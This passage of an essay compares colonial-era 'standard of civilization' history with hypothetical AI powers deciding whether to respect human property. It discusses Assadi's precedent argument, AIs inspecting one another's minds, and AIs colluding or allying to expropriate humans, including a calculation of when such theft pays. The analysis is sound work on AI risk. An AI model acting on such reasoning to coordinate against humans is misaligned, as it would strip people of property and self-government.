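Gong's account suggests an examination with known requirements that a state had to meet before it was admitted. Lai objects that the jurists who supposedly set the examination could not say what it required. Thomas Walker defined international law as the law of civilized nations but admitted that civilization was a purely relative term. Lawrence wrote that no general rule could fix the necessary amount of civilization. The jurists also disagreed about how a state joined. Walker wanted "regular recognition", which he did not define; William Hall thought a state might not need any express act to join; and Lawrence thought the consent of the most important members was enough.

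Diplomats negotiated each case separately, according to what their governments wanted at the time. Lai concludes that the supposed standard was only ever a vocabulary that disguised power politics and gave outsiders hope that they might one day qualify.

Lai is right about the jurists, and the table mostly supports him. Turkey adopted its most thorough legal reform, a civil code on the Swiss model, three years after the capitulations had ended. But the conditions did matter. British merchants in Japan cared how local judges would treat them, so their government insisted on the codes. In practice, reform seems to have been necessary but never sufficient. The members usually also needed a reason to want the candidate's friendship.

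The vagueness helped the members, who could admit a state when they needed it and otherwise find another fault with it. It also helped Japan, which used the same language against its neighbours. Japan had imposed an unequal treaty on Korea in the 1870s, while it was still trying to escape the unequal treaties it was under itself. In an 1885 essay that Shahabuddin discusses, Fukuzawa urged Japan to leave "the bad companions of East Asia" behind and to deal with China and Korea exactly as Westerners did. Japan annexed Korea in 1910.

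### Hawaii after recognition

Hawaii did almost everything Gong's conditions required, and did it early. King Kamehameha III issued a written constitution in 1840 and sent envoys abroad to seek recognition. While they were away, a British naval captain seized the islands, but Britain gave them back after five months. In November 1843 Britain and France jointly recognized Hawaii as an independent state and promised never to take possession of it. The United States recognized it too. Over the next fifty years Hawaii signed treaties with many countries and joined the Universal Postal Union.

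In January 1893 a group of businessmen and lawyers, mostly of American or European descent, overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani of Hawaii. The American minister, who sympathized with them, had asked for the more than 160 American sailors and marines who came ashore the day before, and he recognized the new government almost immediately. After an investigation, President Grover Cleveland told Congress that the United States had done Hawaii a serious wrong. The new government refused to step down, and Cleveland would not use force to remove it. Other states soon recognized it, and the United States annexed the islands in 1898.

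Britain and France had promised only not to take Hawaii themselves, so the United States broke no promise to them, and neither of them had a strong interest in confronting it. Membership gave Hawaii a right to be left alone but did not oblige anyone to defend that right.

Many of the men who overthrew Hawaii's queen lived there, owned land and did well under its laws, and none had arrived with an invading army. Once in power, they replaced the government but kept the property system, which served them. AIs that had prospered under human law might likewise have good reason to protect property but little reason to protect human self-government.

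### What AI powers might test for

European governments wanted to know whether their merchants would be safe and whether a foreign ruler could keep a promise. AI powers might not need the first assurance, but any group that relies on agreements needs to know who will keep them. Humans keep agreements reasonably well by ordinary standards. They have courts, written contracts and diplomats, and they sometimes honour treaties for generations.

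The supplement to If Anyone Builds It describes a much harder test, in which AIs would inspect one another's minds for any plan to steal. If their minds were too hard to read, they could redesign themselves until other AIs could see that they were trustworthy. Two AIs could also oversee the building of a third that both trusted to represent their interests. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this sounds like a lot of trouble, but they expect enormous rewards because many more deals become possible when nobody can break them.

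Humans could not take part in these arrangements. If an AI offered to build a jointly trusted agent with them, they probably could not propose a sound design or tell an honest proposal from a fraudulent one. Minds above some level of skill may be able to spot swindlers reliably, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it extremely unlikely that humanity has reached that level.

This test would be harsher than the standard of civilization in one way, even if the AIs applied it without prejudice. Japan could write a civil code and train lawyers, but legal reform would not make a human brain readable. The test would also measure something the members really needed, so they would have less reason to waive it for a likeable candidate.

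Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, doubts that AIs could pass the test themselves. In *The case for AI property rights*, he explains that rational parties can fail to reach a deal because they can't safely reveal what they know or because nobody can enforce it. Inspecting source code might solve both problems if AIs were ordinary programs, but they are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on huge numbers of numerical values set during training, and he describes them as opaque even to themselves. He is not sure that sharing those values would give AIs any advantage over humans, whose brains can also be scanned. If the parties built an agent together, which he calls a "treaty bot", one of them could hide a flaw in it that a less sophisticated party might not be able to find.

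The comparison with brain scans is the weakest of these replies. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an AXRP podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan points out that developers can examine all of an AI's artificial neurons and keep a record of its training data. Assadi agrees that the study of AI systems' inner workings is ahead of human neuroscience. The objection about hidden flaws also applies most strongly to humans, who would be the less sophisticated party.

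Still, if the replies show that AIs could verify one another only in part, AIs would also have to judge one another by past conduct, and humans have a record of conduct too.

### Amazon and the ice-cream seller

Assadi also argues that the weaker party does not need to understand the stronger party's methods. A man who sells ice cream on a beach has none of Amazon's software, legal structures or procedures for organizing hundreds of thousands of people. He might not understand them even after ten years of lessons, but Amazon does not take his cart. On this view, people can take part in the forms of cooperation they understand, such as owning and selling things, while more capable parties use more elaborate forms among themselves.

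One objection is that humans do not extend property rights to ants. Assadi borrows a reply from the researcher Katja Grace, who pointed out that ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if people could explain the job and offer to pay. Trade fails because ants can't understand an offer. Humans can understand and make offers, so AIs would not face this obstacle.

Filan answers that AIs could come to see humans much as humans see ants. Language was a new level of coordination that other animals couldn't join, and AIs may find another that excludes humans. Humans were the first species on Earth to build a technological civilization, and it would be a strange coincidence if they already had every important means of coordinating. He accepts the Amazon example as evidence that differences in ability rarely amount to a new level of coordination, but not as evidence that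 there are no new levels left to find.

When asked for a concrete example, Filan suggested running accurate simulations of another party. Assadi agreed that this would be valuable, since he would like to simulate a possible business partner in a thousand situations to see whether the man would defraud him. Filan could not say what else the new level would involve, and argued that nobody should expect a human to describe something humans can't grasp. This is fair, but it means his case rests on a single precedent.

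On AXRP, Assadi gives four answers. First, there may be no further leap. Second, a leap may do no harm between parties who start out in the same system of property. Third, some useful AIs might also fail to make the leap and fear being next, which is the precedent argument. Fourth, humans might improve until they could make the leap themselves.

The second answer matters most, as the ice-cream seller's situation helps to show. Amazon and the seller are both subject to a government that neither controls, and police would come if Amazon's employees took the cart. The English East India Company had no such government over it after it gained control of Bengal in the eighteenth century, and its agents forced weavers to sell cloth for less than other buyers would have paid. Assadi could reply that the Company and the weavers had not started in one legal system, and he says his argument depends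 on the parties doing so. He thinks AIs would be more likely to expropriate humans if humans suddenly met a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs, and less likely to if AIs of many kinds had developed gradually inside mixed organizations.

### Delegates, enhancement and the judges

Humans who could not pass an inspection might send an AI able to pass it for them. If that AI truly served them, it could let the other AIs inspect its mind and see that it would keep a bargain on their behalf, so the other AIs would not need to read human brains. Nineteenth-century candidates for membership did something similar when they hired European lawyers. Siam's chief adviser in the 1890s, Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, was a Belgian jurist who had helped found the leading institute of international law.

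Humans would have to know that the delegate was loyal, but they would be much worse at checking this than the AIs it dealt with. China's dependence on Martin shows the risk. He was a sincere teacher who wanted China to join the community of nations, but his own purposes shaped what he told his readers about that community, and they had no way to notice. A delegate could also make a bargain that protected itself but not its clients, since the other AIs would have made their promises to the delegate.

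Enhancement would mean changing humans until they met the test. If Anyone Builds It dismisses augmenting people to compete with superintelligent AIs, although it suggests that humanity could hold back AI development and let people with enhanced intelligence solve the problem first. Assadi is more hopeful, and raises the possibility of emulations, detailed computer copies of particular human brains that researchers could study and improve much as they can AIs. Filan replies that brains didn't evolve to be upgraded, whereas developers could design AIs to be easy to improve. Assadi thinks that humans only have to reach the next level, even if it costs them more, and that they would be willing to pay because so much property is at stake.

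People who enhanced themselves to meet the AI powers' standard might have to keep paying for upgrades, because AIs would be improving too. Enhancement could also divide humans. Japan joined the society of states recognized as civilized, then treated Korea as Europeans had treated Japan. People whom AI powers had accepted might likewise decide to avoid associating with unenhanced humans, as Fukuzawa decided about Japan's neighbours.

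The existing members would judge who had passed, as they did in the nineteenth century. Lawrence said that the powers dealing with a candidate had to judge its case. Those powers benefited from the consular courts they were deciding whether to give up. Holland, who gave Japan a very good report, later wrote the preface to a book by the Japanese navy's legal adviser.

Inspecting minds would leave less room for this kind of discretion than assessing civilization did, because one AI either can or can't predict another's actions to a given accuracy. But the members would still decide how much accuracy to require. They might excuse a powerful AI that refused inspection, just as nobody made the United States give up slavery to remain a member. Humans who asked how much more they had to do might get an answer no clearer than the one Britain gave China in 1902.

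## Rules withheld from outsiders, and how some outsiders gained protection

Delegates from twenty-six governments met at The Hague in the summer of 1899 and agreed, among other things, to ban a kind of bullet. Candidates for membership in international society had struggled to learn what the standard of civilization required, but the delegates stated this rule in one sentence and were just as exact about whom it protected.

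In the *Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets*, the signatory powers promised not to use bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body". The promise bound them only in wars between signatories, and it lapsed as soon as a non-signatory power joined either side.

### The dumdum bullet

Britain was the only power using such bullets. Its army had a new rifle that fired a small bullet in a hard nickel jacket. Soldiers who fought in Chitral, on India's north-west frontier, in 1895 complained that the bullets went through men without stopping them. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, then made a bullet whose jacket left the lead tip bare, so it spread on impact and tore a larger wound.

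Major General John Ardagh, Britain's head of military intelligence, defended the bullet at the conference. He said that in civilized warfare, a soldier with a small bullet wound retires to an ambulance. A savage, he said, keeps coming with two or three bullets through him, and before anyone can explain that he is violating the decisions of the conference, "he cuts off your head". A rule that allows only enough force to put a man out of action assumes that wounded men will stop, and Ardagh claimed that outsiders did not. AIs could make a similar argument about humans. Suppose they agreed to use no more force on one another than it takes to make a party back down, because any AI would back down once it calculated that it had lost. They might decide that the rule should not cover humans, because humans were too stubborn to back down.

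A Russian delegate, Raffalovich, replied that savage and civilized enemies were both men and deserved the same treatment. The chairman, Auguste Beernaert of Belgium, thought the whole meeting agreed, and it voted for the ban by nineteen to one. A Dutch delegate remarked privately that his army preferred hard bullets against its savages because they went through stockades. The declaration, however, protected only people whose governments were parties to it. China, Persia and Siam could sign because Russia had invited them, but it had invited nobody to speak for the Sudanese or the tribes of the Indian frontier.

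Britain could therefore have signed and gone on using dumdums in its colonies. It had insisted on a similar clause in 1868, when governments banned exploding bullets. Ardagh knew this. He wrote that he would have accepted the new ban, which "would have excluded savage warfare", but he doubted that the army's ordinary bullet was good enough even for civilized wars. His speeches about savages were partly a cover for keeping the option of using expanding bullets on Europeans. But in *The Dum-Dum Bullet*, an item in the Manawatu Herald from August 1899, New Zealanders read that the military authorities meant to use it only on "savage opponents" and never in a European war.

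Britain reversed its position in 1907 and told the Dutch government it would join the declaration, according to an exchange of notes in the archive of the FCDO, the British foreign ministry. The ban has since become customary law (Coupland and Loye, 2003, *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*). Customary law generally binds even states that never signed the original agreement, so a rule agreed among a few powers can come to bind others.

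If AIs copied the clause about powers that had not signed, it could do harm of its own. An AI that accepted human allies would release its enemies from the rules, so it would have a good reason to refuse human allies.

### Fighting "savage tribes"

After the First World War, Britain's air force bombed tribesmen in Afghanistan, Somalia and Iraq, and in 1925 French forces shelled Damascus to put down a revolt. The American law professor Quincy Wright asked whether international law required armies to apply the laws of war to people of a different civilization. He noticed that most accounts of the shelling stressed how little damage it had done to Europeans and Americans.

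Elbridge Colby's *How to Fight Savage Tribes* (1927) took up Wright's question in the same law journal. Colby was a captain in the United States Army, and RealClearHistory's *Guerrilla War From Antiquity to Al-Qaeda* (2013) describes his aim as challenging his countrymen's naive faith in international law. He argued that tribes at war made no distinction between fighters and everyone else, so an army fighting them could not be expected to make one either. He added that severity could be more humane because it ended wars sooner. He cited the British army's 1914 legal manual, which applied the rules of international law only between civilized nations and left the treatment of other enemies to the commander's discretion. This discretionary treatment is very close to Hume's gentle usage.

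Colby's second argument, that harshness shortens wars, should apply to wars between France and Germany as well, yet governments did not usually conclude that they should give up the laws of war in Europe. The difference was that a European enemy could retaliate in the same way. His first argument holds a whole people responsible for how some of its fighters behaved, and its contrast with civilized powers had a poor basis. Wright had quoted an English writer who listed what those powers did in colonial wars, such as burning farms and herding women and children into camps.

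Scholars dispute how consistently governments followed Colby's view. Linklater (2013), in *Civilizations and International Society*, writes that the laws of war did not protect people whom Europeans called savages, partly because Europeans did not expect them to reciprocate. Szabla (2023), in *Civilising Violence*, finds that British officials applied the law to such enemies when it suited imperial rule. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, for example, an English court applied international law because the fighting had been on the scale of a war. This benefited British soldiers, who wanted their share of the loot. Giladi (2017), in *The Phoenix of Colonial War*, doubts that "colonial war" was ever a settled legal category. The term might have meant a war with different rules, a war where the usual rules applied differently, or a war with no rules.

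Szabla's best evidence is the Battle of Omdurman in September 1898, where a British-led army destroyed the forces of the Mahdist state in Sudan. The journalist Ernest Bennett reported that servants attached to the army clubbed and shot wounded Mahdists to loot their bodies, and that Britain's Sudanese troops killed many more wounded men without anyone objecting. His report caused an argument in Britain. The government acknowledged that the Geneva Convention of 1864, which protects wounded soldiers, had applied to the battle, because journalists, campaigners and rival empires had made it embarrassing to deny this. The acknowledgment came too late for the men killed at Omdurman, but it could help others later.

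This kind of pressure works when a power has a public that reads the news and cares what its army does. AI powers might have no public. Like Britain, they might have rivals keen to expose their misconduct, but exposure would hurt them only if their reputation depended on how they treat outsiders.

### Native nations between rival empires

In 1701 the Iroquois Confederacy, whose nations lived between French Canada and the English colonies, made agreements with both empires within a few weeks and promised to stay out of their wars. For decades, each empire courted the Iroquois for fear that they would join the other. France also courted its allies around the Great Lakes. It had few settlers there and needed warriors, so its governors gave the chiefs guns, powder and cloth every year.

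*From Borderlands to Borders* (1999), by the historians Jeremy Adelman and Stephen Aron, describes how Native peoples had the most room to bargain in borderlands, the regions that empires contested. They lost that room when governments agreed on borders and no longer needed allies inside them. After Britain conquered Canada in 1760, its commander Jeffery Amherst stopped most of the presents to the Indians and restricted sales of gunpowder, because no rival empire was left to compete for their support. The Indians still had some leverage, but they had to fight to show it. They went to war in 1763 and took eight British forts, after which Britain resumed the presents.

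A new rivalry between Britain and the United States gave Native peoples south of the Great Lakes another chance at protection, but Britain was an unreliable ally. In the peace of 1783, it ceded their land without mentioning them. In 1794, warriors retreating from the Americans after the Battle of Fallen Timbers reached a British fort, but the garrison kept the gates shut to avoid a war. In the 1814 peace talks, British negotiators demanded a permanent Indian territory between the United States and Canada, then dropped the demand when it blocked a treaty. After that, no European power competed for allies in the region. Within a generation, the United States had moved most of the Shawnee and Potawatomi west of the Mississippi.

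To play AIs off against one another, humans would need something that the rivals wanted and could not easily seize or make for themselves. In the early stages they would have plenty, including power stations, chip factories and the cooperation of governments. An AI that treated its human partners well might outcompete one that did not, and humans could demand lasting guarantees in return. They would have to demand them early, because this kind of bargaining power ends if one rival wins or the rivals settle. The Great Lakes nations kept theirs for over a century because European empires were bad at settling their quarrels. AIs that could inspect one another or merge might be much better at it.

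### Siam as a buffer

Rival powers sometimes settle a quarrel by agreeing to leave the weaker party alone. Siam had tried hard to win Britain's good opinion. In 1857 it sent a mission of the highest rank to London, where the delegates astonished Queen Victoria's court by crawling on all fours from the door to the throne. According to *The 'Standard of Civilisation' in World Politics* (Linklater, 2016), they then wrote an eight-page letter asking for forgiveness and for lessons in court etiquette, and the London Gazette praised their deference and good taste.

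Siam's good manners did not bring it help in 1893, when French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok and France demanded the land east of the Mekong, most of what is now Laos. Britain advised Siam to give in. But Britain did not want a French colony on the border of British Burma, and France did not want Britain in Bangkok. In January 1896 the two governments declared that neither would send troops into the basin of the Chao Phraya river, the heart of the country, without the other's consent, or seek exclusive privileges there. The declaration protected Siam even though Siam was not a party to it, but it did not cover Siam's eastern provinces or its possessions in Malaya. By 1909 Siam had lost, by some counts, nearly half the territory its kings had claimed.

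Humans might serve as a similar buffer. Two AIs that feared each other might each prefer human control of a chip factory to control by the other, and this would work even if humans could not defend it. But a buffer only has to be neutral, so if the AIs could design a machine that both trusted to run the factory, they would have no reason to leave it to humans. Britain and France protected only the part of Siam that each wanted to keep from the other, leaving out its outer provinces, and the AIs might limit their protection of humans in the same way.

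### Ethiopia at Adwa and at the League of Nations

Six weeks after the declaration on Siam, Ethiopia defended itself with its own army. Emperor Menelik II had signed a treaty with Italy in 1889. The Amharic version allowed him to use Italy's diplomats in dealing with other powers, but the Italian version obliged him to, which would have made Ethiopia a protectorate. Italy notified the European powers of its protectorate, as the Berlin Act required. Menelik rejected the claim and kept buying rifles, many from France and Russia, which had their own reasons to frustrate Italy. On 1 March 1896 his army of perhaps 100,000 met about 17,000 Italian and Eritrean troops near Adwa and killed around 6,000 of them.

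Italy recognized Ethiopia's full independence that October. Britain and France sent missions to Menelik the following year and negotiated borders with him. European lawyers still held the same view of Ethiopian civilization, but after Adwa their governments expected conquest to be expensive. That was enough for them to treat Ethiopia as a state for almost forty years.

In 1923 Ethiopia gained legal protection that most outsiders never had by joining the League of Nations, whose members promised to respect one another's territory and to cut off trade with any member that went to war in breach of the League's rules. Italy invaded in October 1935. The League condemned the attack within days, and some fifty members agreed to sanctions, but they left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Germany. In December their foreign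 ministers secretly agreed on a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia, and abandoned it only when the press found out. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler later that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week.

In the earlier model of third-party punishment, each member shuns a thief because the others would shun any member that didn't. The League's members had promised in writing to shun an aggressor but had no way to punish a member that didn't, so a government that kept selling to Italy risked very little. Prejudice against Africans can't be the whole explanation, because the League had also failed to stop Japan from taking Manchuria from China and later did little for some European members. But the plan of December 1935 shows how readily two members would trade away a third that mattered less to them.

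Ethiopia had also become less able to do harm. Italy had aircraft and dropped mustard gas, which both countries had agreed not to use. Italian officials justified these methods partly by accusing the Ethiopians of using dumdum bullets. In May 1936 the Italians took Addis Ababa, and in February 1937 they killed thousands of people there in three days. Britain recognized the conquest in 1938, but it helped Ethiopian fighters drive the Italians out in 1941, after Italy had become its enemy.

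Adwa supports the earlier point that a weaker party can deter a stronger one without being its equal. But humans would need to maintain their ability to harm opponents that improved every year. Menelik could buy modern rifles on the world market, while by 1935 his successor could not buy enough aircraft. AIs might be the only sellers of what humans needed. If humans relied instead on a formal place in a society of AI powers, they would want a penalty for any member that ignored its duty to defend them.

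### Doctrines that covered everyone

Some people defended outsiders on principle. Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican theologian at the University of Salamanca, lectured in 1539 on Spain's right to rule the peoples of the Americas. He held that they had owned their land and governed themselves lawfully before the Spanish came, and that being pagan did not take away those rights. He argued that the pope could not give away land he did not own. He also said that discovery gave Spain no better claim to the Americas than the Indians would have had to Spain if they had discovered it.

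Vitoria derived this from natural law, which he thought bound all humans whether or not they had agreed to it. But the same law allowed Spaniards to travel, trade and preach in America, and Spain could wage a just war if the inhabitants forcibly prevented them. Spain could also intervene to save innocent people from human sacrifice. Szabla observes of the scholarship on this period that belief in universal laws could justify war on those who did not yield. The Indians had no part in working out what natural law required, including that they open their ports to foreigners.

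Bartolomé de las Casas, who had held Indian labourers before he gave them up and became a Dominican friar, spent decades pressing the Spanish crown to protect the Indians. In 1542 Charles V issued the New Laws, which forbade the enslavement of Indians and would have gradually ended the grants that gave colonists the use of their labour. Colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce the laws, though the king had already withdrawn the clause they hated most. In 1550 Las Casas debated the justice of the conquests before a royal panel, which never published a verdict. By then, war, forced labour and above all disease had killed nearly all the native people of Hispaniola, where Columbus had founded Spain's first colony. Early in his career, Las Casas had also suggested bringing in African slaves to spare the Indians, which he later bitterly regretted.

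Britain's campaign against the slave trade is much better evidence for the influence of moral doctrine, because a great power spent heavily on it. Parliament banned British subjects from the trade in 1807, and for the next sixty years the navy patrolled the African coast while diplomats pressed other governments to stop. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) estimates that Britain lost about 5,000 lives in the campaign and nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year, much of it in lost business for its merchants and sugar colonies. Rich countries today give a fraction of that share in foreign aid. The costs to include are debatable, and some historians think Britain also gained by making its competitors give up slaves, but it is hard to explain the whole campaign as a search for profit.

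The rules that the powers kept among themselves hindered the suppression of the slave trade. In 1816 a British ship seized a French slaver off West Africa, and the next year an English judge ordered its return because no country had the right to search another's ships in peacetime. He condemned the trade but would not violate the independence of European states to free Africans. Britain had to negotiate a right of search with each government separately. The United States refused until 1862, so slave traders of many nationalities flew the American flag. The British navy freed about 150,000 people, while traders shipped roughly three million across the Atlantic after 1807. Parliament freed the slaves in most of Britain's own colonies in the 1830s and paid their owners £20 million in compensation. The slaves got nothing, and most had to keep working for the same masters for several more years.

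An AI that cared about humans could face the same obstacle as the judge. If another AI were mistreating people on land it controlled, a rule against interfering in other members' affairs would protect that AI from anyone who came to help. The more strictly members respected one another's property, the harder it might be for one of them to rescue outsiders.

Kaufmann and Pape's explanation of the motive is more hopeful. They found that many of the campaigners were Protestants who wanted above all to cleanse their own country of sin, and that the campaigners won partly because governments sometimes needed their votes. Few thought of Africans as equals. So an AI might protect humans for reasons that had little to do with admiring them, for example because it considered theft beneath it. But it would have to hold that value strongly enough to accept large losses. It would also help if the AI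 were as dominant as Britain's navy was after 1815, since a perfect balance of power might have protected fewer slaves.

Impartial values would not necessarily protect human property. An AI that gave equal weight to every being's welfare might think humans owned far more than their share, and feel as entitled to correct this as Vitoria thought the Spaniards were to trade.

### The end of the test

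Most outsiders eventually gained a place in international society because its members stopped judging whether they deserved one. Before that, the members had tried to apply that test more kindly. After the First World War, the victors took over Germany's colonies and parts of the Ottoman Empire as mandates, territories they were to govern under the supervision of the League of Nations. The League's Covenant called the welfare of the inhabitants a "sacred trust of civilisation". Linklater explains that this trust was meant to prepare them for self-rule and restrain the kind of exploitation seen in Leopold's Congo.

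The League of Nations' mandate system restrained the powers very little. France shelled Damascus while it held the mandate for Syria, and Britain bombed Iraqi tribes while it held the mandate for Iraq. A League commission examined annual reports but could not visit the territories, and inhabitants had to send their complaints through the government they were complaining about. Giladi reads one clause of the Covenant, which limited the military training of Africans in some mandates, as a way for Europeans to renew control over colonized people. Linklater notes that most people at the time expected the colonies to need many decades, if not centuries, before they could stand alone. Iraq became formally independent in 1932, but South West Africa, now Namibia, did not become independent until 1990.

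In December 1960 the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, which declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". Eighty-nine countries voted for it, none voted against, and nine abstained, including Britain, France, Portugal and the United States. The resolution took away colonial rulers' right to set a standard of readiness for independence, without claiming that every colony was ready.

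By Linklater's account, the balance of power had shifted in several ways. The Soviet Union and the United States both opposed the European empires, at least officially, and competed for the support of new states. National movements had become too strong to suppress easily, and many people in the imperial countries had come to agree with them. Former colonies also had votes in the United Nations, which sixteen African countries had joined that autumn, so recent outsiders helped write the rule for colonies still waiting for independence.

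The Congo had become independent that June, seventy-five years after Leopold took it. Few people alive when his agents arrived can have lived to see it. Portugal fought long wars to keep Angola and Mozambique, and held them until 1975.

A change like this would take time, and humans would need their position to improve as it passed. Nearly a third of the world's people lived in colonies and other dependent territories in 1945, and they had gained weapons, education and allies while two world wars exhausted Europe. Humans among AI powers would more likely see their share of the world's power fall. Their best hope of a similar change would be a shift in opinion among the AIs, like the one in Britain and France. Humans would have to survive until then, which would be easier if they had land and some means of support than if they were dependants.

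Resolution 1514 also did nothing for the Cherokee, the Yolngu or the other peoples whom settlers outnumbered in their own countries. The day after adopting it, the Assembly passed another resolution that in practice confined the duty to decolonize to territories geographically separate from the country ruling them. These peoples waited until 2007 for a United Nations declaration of their rights, and it does not give them independence. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States at first voted against it. AIs that ran the farms, factories and offices of every human country would be settlers in this sense, because they would not be geographically separate from the people they had displaced.

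## Would AIs that respect one another's property respect ours?

AIs that ran the offices and factories of human countries might also hold money in human banks and own shares in human companies, if the law let them. Some people think this would protect humans better than any treaty, because AIs that robbed humans would damage the property system their own wealth depended on.

### From Hanson's law to Assadi's precedent

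In "Prefer Law to Values" (October 2009), Robin Hanson argued that people should want robots, like immigrants, to be capable and law-abiding, and don't need to care very much what else they value. He thought both his students and the experts at a workshop he attended had missed this main point. When he asked his students what kind of future robots they wanted, most chose weak ones that would be short-lived and easy to kill. The experts cared more about giving robots the right values. Hanson expected robots to be useful partners at first, and humans to live among them later as retirees. In both periods, he thought, the important thing was a law that both sides accepted, so that neither turned to theft or revolt.

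Hanson gave little reason to expect that robots would use the same law with humans as among themselves. Assadi, who cites Hanson's essay, offers a reason in the precedent argument, which is that if AIs robbed humans, each AI would have to fear being robbed next.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could change the Constitution to take it all, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because a seizure would make people everywhere wonder whose property was next. Owners would stop investing, and even people who lost nothing would have less to buy. He also cites the Bolsheviks, who seized Russia's factories and requisitioned its grain between 1918 and 1921. He said on AXRP that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, though a civil war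 was going on at the time.

In his view, secure property is a focal point, an arrangement people keep because each expects the others to keep it. It doesn't require the owners to be strong, popular or useful. Even if humans did no work and lived on rents and dividends, robbing them would still weaken the arrangement.

Neither example closely matches the case of AIs and humans. The Bolsheviks took property from the people whose work fed the cities, so output would have fallen even if nobody else had drawn a lesson from it. Oregonians have no reason to think that a government willing to rob Alaskans would spare them, but AIs might see a much clearer difference between themselves and humans. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, pointed out that he was in much the same position as an Alaskan, but that AIs doing all the useful work would not be in the same position as humans doing none.

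### How much fear it takes

Suppose ten AIs consider taking everything humans own, worth 50 in total, and dividing it equally. Each would gain 5, and each already has 100. If the theft raises an AI's chance of later losing its own property by *p*, its expected loss is 100 × *p*. It does better to refuse when

100 × *p* > 5, or *p* > 0.05.

A rise of more than five percentage points in its own risk is therefore enough to deter it. These figures are illustrative, but the threshold is always human wealth divided by the AIs' total wealth, here 50 / 1,000. If the AIs' wealth grew to 10,000 while humans still had 50, the threshold would fall to half a percentage point. This helps humans, since Assadi expects AIs to end up owning most property whatever humans do. But humans also own land, which AIs can't make more of, and its value might rise along with the AIs' wealth.

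The harder question is how large *p* would be. Let *q* be the chance that the thieves' new rule, "only AIs have property rights", fails to hold and they go on to rob some AIs too. Let *v* be the chance that a particular AI is then among the victims. Its added risk is

*p* = *q* × *v*.

With *q* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.2, the risk rises by ten points, and an AI expects to lose 10 to gain 5. With *q* = 0.05 and the same *v*, the risk rises by one point, so the AI expects to lose only 1 and the theft is worthwhile. The AIs are equally rich and selfish in both cases, and differ only in how far they trust one another not to move on from stealing from humans to stealing from other AIs.

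Lost investment would add to the cost. Even an AI that was sure of its own safety would be worse off after the theft if frightened neighbours stopped working and its assets lost more than a twentieth of their value. But the neighbours would be frightened only if they doubted the new rule, so this cost also depends on *q*.

Assadi accepts that his argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by moving to a different focal point. He considers three alternatives: property rights for a single superintelligence, for AIs with superhuman skill at coordinating, and for AIs simply because they are AIs. The last is the most worrying for humans, because almost anyone can tell an AI from a human.

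### Hens, mice and slaves

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs would trust such a line. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. Nobody who sees him concludes that he is a thief, and his neighbours don't start locking their doors. AIs could likewise take from humans and remain perfectly honest with one another. On this view, *q* in the notation above is close to zero.

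The hen example shows that a line of this kind can be very stable, but the hen never owned her eggs under any rule the neighbours relied on. Humans would have owned their property under the same law as the AIs, so taking it would be more like robbing an old man too frail to stop the thief, which does worry neighbours.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city of mice, where the law gives animals most of the property, to argue that such ownership can't last, whatever the law says. Yet human law protects many owners who couldn't run or defend what they own. A baby can inherit a fortune, and for twenty years it is managed by trustees who could easily cheat her. Courts usually protect her, but the judges were once children and many have children. The people in charge of the city have never been mice, and an AI would never have been human, so it would need some other reason to think it might one day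 be treated as humans were.

American slavery is a more serious problem for the precedent argument, because enslaved and free people were all human and lived under one legal system. By 1860 there were nearly four million slaves in the United States, while white Americans' property was about as secure as anyone's in the world. A white farmer who owned no slaves could watch an enslaved family lose its wages, its home and its children without fearing for his own farm. A Virginia law of 1662 gave every child the mother's status. Together with skin colour, this made it fairly clear who was at risk, and the division lasted for about two centuries.

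It also affected people who already owned property. Anthony Johnson arrived in Virginia in 1621 as an African captive, gained his freedom, acquired 250 acres and defended his property in court. After he died in 1670, a jury awarded the colony land he had left in Virginia because he was "a Negroe and by consequence an alien". His white neighbours had no reason to fear that the same ruling would be applied to them.

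Defenders of the precedent argument reply that people don't always side with those who resemble them. Germany and Britain fought each other in two world wars, each alongside allies less like itself, and white Americans eventually fought each other over slavery. This is true, but slavery had lasted for generations by then. Slave owners also had a reason to keep their slaves alive, which AIs would not have if human labour was worth nothing to them.

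AIs might even agree on whose property to respect without discussing it. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a 2023 LessWrong post by Thane Ruthenis, argues that superintelligent AIs would independently discover the same best ways of reasoning. Each could then predict the others from its own conclusions, and they could reach deals on that basis. If every AI concluded that the others would exclude humans, that would be enough to sustain the exclusion. But this assumes that all of them reason equally well. A weaker AI might conclude instead that the stronger ones would exclude it too.

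### Who would be next

In 1536 the English Parliament closed monasteries with incomes below £200 a year and gave their property to Henry VIII. In the same act, Parliament praised the larger monasteries, whose abbots sat in the House of Lords, but by 1540 Henry had closed those too. Ordinary landowners kept their property throughout, and many bought monastic land cheaply. When Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, she had to let the buyers keep that land.

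Assadi expects lines among AIs to be more like the first. He imagines three kinds of AI, with A the weakest and C the most capable. The A's might still do useful work when humans no longer can, but newer AIs will eventually outclass them. The A's will then have savings but nothing to sell, like the humans. If the rule by then is that useful parties may rob useless ones, the A's will be robbed next, and they can foresee this.

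This assumes that AI keeps improving long after humans become obsolete. Filan found that plausible, though he thought progress might stop at some physical limit. Assadi answered that fashions would still change, so an AI ideal for making one popular toy could lose its place to an AI better at making the next.

Suppose, then, that the ten AIs from the earlier example still have 100 each but differ in age.

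| AIs | Rise in the chance of losing their own property | Expected loss to each | Gain to each if all ten share | Better off taking part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three oldest | 20 points | 20 | 5 | No |
| Four in the middle | 8 points | 8 | 5 | No |
| Three newest | 1 point | 1 | 5 | Yes |

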